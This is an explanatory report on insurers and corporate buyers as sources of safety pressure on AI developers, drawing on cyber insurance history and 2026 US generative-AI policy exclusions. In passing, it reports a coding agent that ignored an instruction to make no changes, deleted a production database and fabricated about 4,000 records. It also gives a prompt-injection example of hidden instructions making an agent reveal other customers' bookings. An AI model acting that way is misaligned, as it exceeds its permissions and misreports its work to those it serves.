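# Insurers and corporate buyers as a source of safety pressure on AI developers

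## How a purchase or an insurance policy could change an AI developer's safety work

Companies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) products, and the insurers that cover those companies, can lose money when the products fail. Both can therefore ask how a supplier tests its AI. If the answer is poor, the buyer can refuse the contract, and the insurer can refuse the policy or charge more for it. Some insurers and AI governance researchers hope that these demands will reach the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lead them to do safety work that no law requires. Whether that happens depends largely on how many contracts separate the model's developer from the company making the demands.

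For example, a travel company might buy a customer-service agent, an AI system that can answer messages about bookings and refunds and also take actions such as issuing a refund. The vendor that sells the agent pays a developer for access to a model the developer trained, and adds its own instructions, filters and connections to the booking system. The travel company is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own business. An insurer covers the travel company against claims from customers and passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

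*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

### Who can see the developer's tests

The developer knows the most about its model, including the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal evaluations. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

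The vendor has test results and logs for its own product. It has whatever information about the underlying model the developer publishes or the vendor's contract entitles it to. It can also send the model prompts and study the replies, but *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a company in this position cannot probe the model the way it could probe its own.

European law gives the vendor a little more. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on them. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written jointly with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, these companies get only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The fuller file, with the training method and the reasons for the main design choices, goes only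 to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Anything further depends on a written agreement, which the developer can refuse by citing trade secrets. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for such agreements in high-risk uses, but the Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. They studied software for screening job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. A refund agent would normally fall outside that class, so the travel company's vendor would have even less leverage.

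The travel company has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer. It can question the vendor during its supplier review (the checks a buyer makes before and during a contract), but the vendor can pass on only the information it has. Public sources will not supply the rest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

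The insurer is further away still, since its only contract is with the travel company. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for an AI insurance market, list what an insurer should find out from an applicant. Does the agent deal with customers? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? Who manages AI risk, and can that person explain the main safeguards? The list goes on to access controls, incident logs and records of tests before launch. Nearly all of it concerns the applicant's own arrangements. (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and certification, so the proposal comes from a business with a stake in the market.)

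Trout and colleagues also want insurers to form partnerships with developers. The developer would tell the insurer which model version the insurer's customer runs, whether the customer has switched on the developer's content filters, and how often those filters block a request. These partnerships would not involve inspecting the developer itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a vendor that builds on a model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. It proposes that independent auditors examine developers, with confidential access to their systems and records. Insurers could then offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, giving those businesses a financial reason to prefer them. This is the most direct account available of how a policy sold to a travel company might change a developer's safety work,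 but it depends on the audits existing first.

Some chains are shorter. A large company may buy a model straight from the developer, and an insurer may cover the developer itself.

### What the insurer sells

Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, on what terms, and at what price (the premium). The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Many business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover AI losses even though nobody has priced that risk. Insurers call this silent cover. Affirmative cover expressly insures AI losses. Trout and colleagues put the limits on current affirmative AI policies at up to $50 million.

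They also propose a formula for the premium, and it shows where safety testing could affect the price. At its core is the expected loss:

cost of an incident × probability of an incident per unit of use × amount of use

The insurer adjusts this expected loss for the system's design, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, then divides by one minus its profit margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel company's agent handles 200,000 conversations a year and makes a mistake that costs $300 in one out of every 10,000. The expected annual loss is 20 × $300, or $6,000. With a 20% margin and no other adjustments, the premium is $7,500. A model that halved the error rate would save the company $3,750 a year. That is unlikely to change any developer's training plans, but the same saving across many thousands of customers might, if they knew about it when they chose a model.

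Insurance can also lead customers to take less care because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it with inspections, safety conditions and deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the customer still pays). Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts the danger but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where the customer already had too little reason to be careful.

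Unlike an individual deployer, an insurer has to worry that a fault in a shared model could cause correlated losses, with many policyholders claiming at once. That ought to make insurers curious about developers. Trout and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the business market for access to models, but they advise insurers for now to exclude losses that arise from failures of the underlying model. This is sensible protection for the insurer, but it leaves the insurer little reason to ask the developer about the model's faults. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without good logs nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the vendor's set-up.

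### What the tests can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. It helps a buyer draw up a shortlist, but Trout and colleagues think it is a poor guide to the price of insuring a particular system.

To estimate how often an AI system will fail, insurers prefer a performance evaluation, which tests the system under the conditions it will meet in use. For a travel company's customer service agent, this might mean running several thousand realistic conversations and counting how often the agent misstates the refund rules. The resulting failure rate can stand in for the claims history that insurers do not yet have. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail, for instance by hiding instructions in a customer's message so that the agent reveals other people's bookings. This gives some idea of how bad the worst losses could be. Two agents that run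 on the same model can get very different results because their vendors use different filters and instructions, so a good score may not reflect any effort by the model's developer.

Evaluators also test for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks that reveal whether it could, say, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Both developers and government bodies run such tests. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then dealt with. A travel company has no commercial use for these results because they would not help it predict refund errors. It also could not always buy them. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments might share summary scores from classified tests with insurers, because no private evaluator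 could produce such scores.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Failures of product reliability and security hurt the buyer directly. Air Canada had to honour a discount after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Replit's coding agent, told to make no changes, deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records. Trout and colleagues use both as examples of what insurers should expect to cover.

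Frontier safety means preventing the most capable models from causing catastrophic harm, such as by helping with weapons or large cyberattacks, or by escaping human control. Most victims of such harm would have no contract with the developer, its customers or any insurer involved.

A buyer's self-interest guards against everyday errors much better than against catastrophes. The travel company pays for wrong refunds, can measure them in a trial and can avoid them by choosing another product. None of this holds for a catastrophe. If a stranger uses the same developer's model to design a pathogen, the travel company is no safer for having bought its agent from someone else, and it would not expect to be liable if it had bought from that developer. The losses could also far exceed a $50 million limit. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion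 for the United States alone.

Trout compares AI safety to fire safety. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but the owner does not count their benefit and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street would count it. But Trout acknowledges that insurers do not want to offer explicit cover for AI catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help mostly with the operational risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They add that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling to businesses, so corporate buyers cannot put pressure on them by withholding purchases.

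Even for ordinary product errors, the developer only partly shares the buyer's interest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing firms, using travel agencies with chatbots as its example. The developer decides how much safety training to give its AI model. Each firm then bargains over its access fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Only the firms lose money from accidents. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but the bargaining leaves it with only part of the extra value.

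When firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the developer in Tsoy's model invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to the firms' particular tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the developer invests a quarter of the ideal amount.

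The firms make up the difference with their own training, so the finished chatbots are no less safe. But each firm's training improves only its own chatbot, so other users of the underlying AI model don't benefit. If real markets work this way, a buyer can get a safer chatbot without the developer doing anything. The theoretical model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, where the firms would have no comparable losses to avoid.

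Reliability and frontier safety overlap in places. An agent that ignores an order to stop can delete its owner's database today, and the same tendency in a far more capable system is part of what people fear about loss of control. Pressure from buyers to make agents more reliable could therefore lead to some work on loss of control. That work would be a side effect, and it would not extend to risks such as help with weapons, which do not resemble any customer-service failure.

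### Five questions for any claimed influence

A demand can fail at any step before it changes a developer's practices, and a developer can change its practices for reasons unrelated to customers. Five questions help to tell whether a demand actually influenced a developer.

1. What did the buyer or insurer ask for? Success in getting refund errors down is not evidence about weapons.
2. Did anyone other than the developer check the answer? Trout and colleagues observe that insurance applicants often fill in questionnaires wrongly, sometimes through misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose. A developer that describes its own tests has the same opportunity.
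3. Did price, cover or a contract depend on it? If the travel company would have signed whatever the vendor wrote on the form, the form was paperwork.
4. Did the developer change anything? A vendor that adds a filter or switches to another model has changed its own product. A new test, a stronger safeguard or a delayed release at the developer would count.
5. Does the change trace back to the buyer or insurer, and not to law, reputation or the developer's own plans? This is usually the hardest to establish. A developer may publish an evaluation because a regulator expects it, because bad publicity is expensive or because its staff always meant to. A dated request followed by a matching change is better evidence, and so is a contract clause, or a safeguard that only the customers who asked for it receive.

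## Cyber insurance and security controls, 2018 to 2026

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data theft, ransom attacks and other computer security failures. It is the best-measured precedent for AI insurance. Insurers have sold it for about two decades, and US regulators collect figures on it. Its customers mostly run software that another company wrote, much as the travel company runs an agent on a developer's model. After heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, insurers began to require particular security measures. Researchers still disagree about how much safer this made the customers, and there is much less evidence that it changed the software.

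### From questionnaires to required controls

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff trace the cyber insurance market to a 2002 California law, the first in any US state to make companies report breaches of personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal bills. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected.

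Officials soon hoped that insurance would also prevent breaches. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and then offer discounts for them, as home insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, faster than any regulator could change its rules.

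The insurer had each applicant fill in a long form on whether it encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly and had a plan for a breach. Even an honest answer could mislead. A company might use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password, but forget to switch it on for some old accounts, and an attacker needs only one of those.

Insurers at first had little power to require more security controls. Trout and colleagues explain that when insurers compete hard for customers and prices are low, an insurer with strict conditions tends to lose business to a laxer one. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers were then surprised by the claims of 2019 and 2020 from ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays, and they doubled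 or tripled premiums for many customers. Insurers could now insist on controls that had been optional, and multi-factor authentication became a common minimum.

Insurers probably sped up the spread of multi-factor authentication, but nobody has separated their influence from the fear caused by ransomware attacks, which gave every company a reason to add the control, whether or not it had a policy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* attributes the spread to insurers' nervousness in the 2010s. Trout and colleagues think the control spread too late to blunt the ransomware losses because insurers had lacked leverage earlier.

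Insurers' methods of checking have improved more clearly. Many now scan an applicant's systems from the internet, roughly as an attacker would, which takes minutes. A scan can detect a server that lacks an important update, but it cannot show whether the company's staff could restore its backups. Some insurers keep scanning through the policy year and alert the customer when a new weakness appears. Others have agreements with cloud companies, which can show them how a customer has configured its account. Large clients with complicated systems still get a closer examination by people. Even so, Schwarcz and Wolff found in 2025 that many insurers kept relying on questionnaires, because brokers and clients dislike intrusive checks and can switch insurers.

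The price of cyber insurance depends partly on the buyer's security. Trout and colleagues report that insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with strong controls, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and robust backups. Two of the three sources they cite are academic papers from 2019, before the worst of the ransomware losses. The third is an announcement by Coalition, a cyber insurer, about its own credits. On a hypothetical premium of $40,000, the full 25% discount would save $10,000 a year, which might pay for multi-factor authentication but not for people to watch the network at night.

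Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. This is compatible with discounts for good security, since an insurer can base the initial premium on a company's size and sector and then reduce it. For many customers, the risk of being refused a policy probably matters more than the discount, because they need insurance to win contracts.

### What loss ratios can show

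An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it spends paying and handling claims. If the security controls insurers require prevent attacks, insurers that enforce them well should have lower loss ratios than their rivals.

Trout and colleagues tested this with figures that US regulators collected from the 20 largest cyber insurance groups for 2018 to 2024. They divided the groups into quartiles by loss ratio. The best quartile's ratio stayed more than 20% below the market average throughout the period, and was 29% below it on average. It fell as low as 16% in one year, while the worst quartile's reached 101%, meaning those insurers spent more on claims than they took in. The gap between the two widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security lead to fewer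 and smaller claims.

The figures are real, but they support that reading only weakly. Sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees that the best quarter of insurers will beat the worst, even if skill plays no part. If 20 equally careful insurers had ratios that varied by luck alone, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lowest five would average about 49 points below the highest five, which is close to the 2019 gap. It would be stronger evidence if the same few insurers led year after year, but the group averages don't show which insurers were in each group. Trout and colleagues name two insurers, Corvus and Beazley, that combine low reported ratios with active help for customers. Two successful firms are a weak test, because other insurers may have offered the same help and done badly.

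A general rise in claims could also explain why the gap widened in 2020. If claims had risen by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would have risen by 40%, and a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74 without any change in how insurers performed relative to one another.

Higher premiums can also lower the ratio. If the insurer with the 60% ratio doubled its premiums and kept the same customers and claims, its ratio would fall to 30%, but its customers would be no safer. Trout and colleagues themselves say the gap narrowed again once higher premiums began to offset the losses.

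The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Trout and colleagues cite, estimated that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. An insurer can get that benefit by turning away companies with poor security, but a rejected company becomes safer only if it improves its security to qualify. Otherwise it buys a policy from a less careful insurer or goes uninsured. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing cannot explain all the variation between insurers, and list risk selection, required controls and security advice as further causes. All three may well matter, but only the last two directly make a customer safer, and the loss ratios cannot show how much of the difference those two explain.

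### The German figures

Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. At first glance, this seems to be stronger evidence that insured companies had learned to protect themselves much better than others.

Their source is Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which describes the numbers differently. It attributes the 70% to "insurance industry figures" without naming a source, and the 250% is the growth in the economic impact of cybercrime. The two numbers therefore don't come from a single survey that asked insured and uninsured companies the same questions. Allianz's only reference for the comparison is a set of charts that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, published in August 2024. Allianz also doesn't say which four years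 it means.

Bitkom's headline total covers more than cybercrime. According to Euro Security's *Economic Security 2025*, it counts damage from theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, which came to €205.9 billion in 2023, €266.6 billion in 2024 and €289.2 billion in 2025. Cyberattacks caused around 70% of the 2025 total. The claimed rise of 250% in four years cannot be reconstructed from what Allianz published, but it is not absurd, since it implies growth of about 37% a year and Bitkom's total grew by 29% from 2023 to 2024.

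If the 70% refers to what insurers paid, policy limits would hold it down. Suppose a company has a limit of €1 million, and the cost of a typical attack on it rises from €1 million to €3.5 million. The company's loss has risen by 250%, but the insurer's payment has not changed. Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. Growth in the number of insured companies would push the figure up, since total payments would rise even if each company became safer.

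Insured companies also differ from uninsured ones before they buy a policy. Tresa Stephens, who runs Allianz's North American cyber business, says that buyers of cyber insurance "tend to be risk aware" and more willing to invest in security. Such companies would probably have done better than average even without insurance. Resilient organisations may also be more likely to buy insurance in the first place, which could explain why only 7% of highly resilient organisations in a World Economic Forum survey cited by Allianz said they had no cyber insurance.

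Allianz's claims data give some support to the idea that precautions work. In the first half of 2025 it received about 300 claims, roughly as many as a year before, but the overall severity of claims fell by more than half, and claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent. Michael Daum, Allianz's head of cyber claims, credits customers' spending on security and early detection. In Allianz's example of a manufacturer with 2,000 employees, an attack costs about €20,000 in repairs if the company catches the attacker on one or two computers, but about €20 million if the attacker gains control of the whole network.

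Even if that example is typical, it shows the value of early detection, not of insurance. Police operations against two leading ransomware groups in early 2024 may also have helped. Some attackers have moved on to easier victims. Daum says the specialists who help Allianz's customers after an attack are mostly busy with uninsured and smaller companies. A control that diverts attackers to other companies is worth paying for if you are the customer, but it improves overall security less than the insurer's figures suggest.

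A better test would follow similar companies over time and compare those whose insurers had just begun to require a control with those whose policies had not yet come up for renewal. Neither the American nor the German figures come from such a comparison.

### The sceptics' case

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers helped companies pay for the damage from cyberattacks, but argue that they did little to prevent the attacks. They argue that AI insurance will likewise pay for losses but do little to prevent them.

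The argument begins with insurers' lack of information about attacks. US law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet about those to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers could learn from their own claims, but attackers changed methods as defences improved, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. This is why insurers were unprepared for the surge in ransomware.

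Insurers often could not learn from claims which controls worked. After an attack, the insurer supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Because people suing the company may later obtain any written report, the lawyer may prefer that nobody record which safeguards were missing. This protects the company in court but deprives the insurer of the evidence it needs to decide what to require from future customers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers ask for encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which prevents the most harm.

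Without that evidence, and without a cheap way to inspect each customer, insurers base prices on revenue and sector. A company that invests in security then sees little change in its premium and concludes that the investment isn't worth much. The insurer may still make money without knowing which customers are careful, because its premiums only need to cover claims across all of them.

Trout and colleagues describe scholars as generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. They cite, among others, Wolff's 2022 book and Adriko and Nurse's 2024 study of insurers' application forms.

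Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. Few laws require companies to report AI failures, and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI to write the malicious code. Experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and red teaming but on little else about how to make a general-purpose system safe, and most insurers do not employ people who could judge the results. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and could become numerous enough to model, and for narrow AI systems, for which a few insurers have sold performance guarantees for years. For other AI systems, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure only in 2022, twenty years after California's breach law, a delay that Schwarcz and Wolff blame partly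 on the belief that insurers would collect the data.

### The reply

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance sometimes reduces harm and sometimes increases it, and that harm falls only if the insurer's conditions and prices outweigh moral hazard. Trout expects less benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because customers already punish the seller for those. He expects more benefit for catastrophes that hurt people who didn't buy the product.

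On this view, cyber insurance is a hard case and a poor basis for general conclusions. Trout argues that insurers' success depends partly on how fast a risk changes, how concentrated the losses are, and whether outsiders can exploit the coverage. Cyber risk is difficult on all three counts.

Trout and colleagues point to anaesthesia as a case where insurers did better. After premiums climbed in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists joined with malpractice insurers to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project is widely regarded as a major cause of the decline. Cyber insurers had no comparable arrangement until 2021, when several large ones formed CyberAcuView to combine their data.

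AI insurers might find it easier to pool data in this way. Companies have less reason to hide how often a chatbot invents facts than to hide the details of a break-in, because the error rate does not help an attacker much and identifies no customer. Insurers can also test an AI system directly instead of waiting for claims.

These are good reasons to think that AI insurance could do better than cyber insurance, but the record of cyber insurance itself is still poor. AI also shares the problem that hurt cyber insurers most, which is that the systems and the attacks on them change within months. Anaesthesia, by contrast, changed slowly enough for doctors to learn from old claims.

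The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither expects freely competing insurers to make AI developers safer on their own. Trout and colleagues agree that competition pushed cyber insurers towards lax standards, and they want reinsurers and industry bodies to set minimum requirements that rivals cannot undercut. Trout goes further and argues that insurers will not realise their full potential with frontier AI unless governments introduce a carefully designed insurance mandate. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to regulate AI companies directly.

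### How insurance can encourage ransom attacks

Cyber insurance has an additional problem that fire insurance mostly lacks: the policy can attract criminals.

A company whose policy covers ransoms can pay more easily than one that must find the money itself. If restoring the files and losing two weeks of business would cost $5 million, both the company and its insurer may prefer to pay a $1 million ransom. But the payment finances the next attack and confirms that ransomware is profitable. Much of the later cost falls on companies with a different insurer or none.

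Trout and colleagues call this third-party moral hazard and treat it as one reason scholars doubt cyber insurance. They cite, among other works, *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance*, by the legal scholars Logue and Shniderman. Required controls work in the opposite direction, because a company with good backups can refuse to pay a ransom. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Attackers have also adapted. They now often steal data before they lock it, and backups don't protect against a threat to publish it.

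The mechanism applies only partly to AI. A criminal might gain by tricking an AI agent that handles refunds into sending money, whether or not an insurer covers the loss, but no criminal gains when the agent misquotes the refund rules by accident.

### What reached the software makers

Cyber insurers placed nearly all their demands on policyholders, who had to switch on multi-factor authentication, keep backups and train their staff. The forms also routinely asked whether customers installed updates promptly, but even this left customers to install the repairs for the software maker's mistakes. Insurers approved of customers that patched quickly, while the maker could go on selling the faulty product.

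Insurers knew that correlated losses could come from the few suppliers on which most of their customers relied. Schwarcz and Wolff give Microsoft's Windows and Amazon's cloud service as examples. Insurers protected themselves with measures that did not require Microsoft or Amazon to change anything. They limited how much cover they sold, kept deductibles high, excluded some catastrophes, asked governments to share the largest losses, and passed about half of all cyber premiums on to reinsurers.

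The law also protected software makers. Courts long ago threw out the disclaimers that once shielded the makers of physical products, but similar terms in software contracts still stand, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*. An insurer that has paid a customer's claim therefore has a harder time recovering the money from the company that wrote the faulty code. If the loss stays with the customer, the customer is also the one under pressure to prevent it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models — Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues more generally that insurance probably won't lead companies to bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable. The comments appeared on the Institute for Law & AI's website but give only their authors' views.

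Some pressure did reach software companies. Technology companies buy insurance against claims from their customers. Allianz groups claims under these policies with media liability, and reports that together they made up a quarter of its large cyber claims by value in the first half of 2025, up from 21% in 2024. Many arose from lawsuits over poor service, technical failures or privacy. An insurer facing such claims has a reason to ask software companies how they test their products. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages in history. One study put the direct losses to America's 500 largest companies at $5.4 billion. Losses from technical failures then appeared among Allianz's large claims for the first time. Allianz advises customers to manage suppliers through contracts, monitoring and audits, which leaves it to buyers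 to press software makers.

Security companies also gained customers when insurers required intrusion-detection software or offered discounts for it. Allianz cites a forecast that the market for outsourced detection and response will grow from about $3 billion in 2024 to $12 billion by 2034. Insurance requirements are only one cause of that growth, and the spending pays for protection around other companies' products without making those products safer. Cloud companies that work with insurers supply data about how customers use their services, but the agreements do not give insurers a say in how the cloud companies build those services.

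Car insurers, unlike most cyber insurers, put pressure on manufacturers by testing the product itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings that buyers can compare. Manufacturers stood to lose sales if their cars did badly, and they redesigned them to score better. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from the 2010–2016 model years than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. Cyber insurers mostly examined how each customer had set up its systems, so a bad result cost the customer money but did not affect the software maker's sales.

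## The 2026 exclusions of generative AI from business liability policies

Since 2025, dozens of American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude generative AI losses from ordinary business policies, whereas car insurers tested the product. The exclusions would apply regardless of which model the customer uses or how well it has been tested. Nobody has published figures on how often insurers use this permission.

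### What the forms remove

Many American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when outsiders sue over certain kinds of harm. Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B to "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most insurers use as the basis for these policies. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026.

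| Form | Policy it modifies | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

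CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's one-page *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able to create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The other forms use the same definition. Verisk took the definition from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article for independent insurance agents.

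The word "responses" makes it unclear which systems the definition of generative AI covers. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates insurers' fears with a camera system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods. Such a system only sorts good items from bad, so an insurer would have to argue that a pass mark is a "response" to use the exclusion.

The phrase "arising out of" is likely to cause more disputes. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes a scenario in which an error in a drawing made with AI contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's own staff reviewed and approved the drawing. Carrier Management reports that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret these exclusions.

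W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors and officers (claims against a company's managers), errors and omissions (claims over faulty professional services), and fiduciary liability. Its definition of AI, quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2026), covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". That would include a bank's fraud-detection software as well as a chatbot.

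Berkley's exclusion also applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), the exclusion extends to staff training, internal AI policies, dealings with vendors and public statements about AI. If shareholders sued an executive for exaggerating the company's AI, the policy would not cover the claim.

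The two exclusions would affect the travel company with the refund agent differently. General liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses such as a wrong refund, so CG 40 47 would change little for those claims. That exclusion would matter if the agent wrongly told a customer with a nut allergy that a meal was safe. Claims over bad refund advice fall under errors and omissions insurance, and Berkley's exclusion would remove that cover.

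### Filings and actual use

An ISO form changes a customer's cover only when an insurer adds it to that customer's policy. An insurer that wants to use the form generally has to file it with the regulator in each state. Its underwriters then decide whether to attach it to a particular policy, usually when the policy begins or is renewed. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, quotes an AI exclusion from an actual policy and advises clients that they may be able to negotiate such wording.

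The public figures cover the filings. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, mostly on ISO's templates. It also cites an April 2026 report in *The Information* that regulators had approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none.

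An insurer that files in every state creates about fifty records, so 4,078 records are equivalent to roughly 80 nationwide filings. A record "in force" means that the insurer is allowed to use the exclusion in that state, whether it has added it to a hundred thousand policies or to none. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), relies on the same 2,369 records and contains no count of policies.

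AIG filed for an exclusion, but CSIS reports that the company has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in an interview that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, also had no data on adoption when they published their study in September 2026. ISO forms of all kinds appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but this figure does not measure how widely insurers use the optional generative AI exclusions.

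Filings can also understate the use of exclusions. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, mostly do not have to file their policy wording. Big I reports that some of them introduced AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect.

Insurers also have a commercial reason to avoid broad exclusions. McMullin expects insurers to adopt some version of an exclusion quickly, but she notes that a broad one makes a policy less attractive to buyers, who now use AI in most of what they do. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The boldest forecast came from George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for the excluded losses. He told Big I that 95% of insurers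 would use the exclusions immediately.

### Two attempts to map the market

RAND's study, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, drew on insurers' regulatory filings, databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. Hinton describes three groups of insurers. Some, such as Berkley, exclude AI losses. Others, including Munich Re, AXA XL and a few specialists, expressly cover them. The largest group neither excludes AI losses nor expressly covers them.

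The researchers found the excluding insurers in the filings but inferred the silent group by elimination. This is reasonable, but it would count an insurer as silent if its exclusion appeared only in wording it never had to file. The same insurer can also fall into different groups for different kinds of policy. Silent cover remains common in 2026, even though insurers now have forms to end it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports a July estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in such cover, most of it unpriced. AIUC sells AI policies, so it gains if insurers and their customers are alarmed by silent cover.

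A policy that is silent on AI may well pay AI-related claims. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI liability and that worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. RAND's researchers stress that cover is uncertain, since silence keeps it possible but makes a dispute more likely.

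*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats, such as invented facts, deepfake fraud and hidden instructions that hijack an agent, with each of 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions, making 1,430 pairs. Three people independently coded each pair as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, and discussed disagreements. They worked from insurers' websites, public filings and the trade press.

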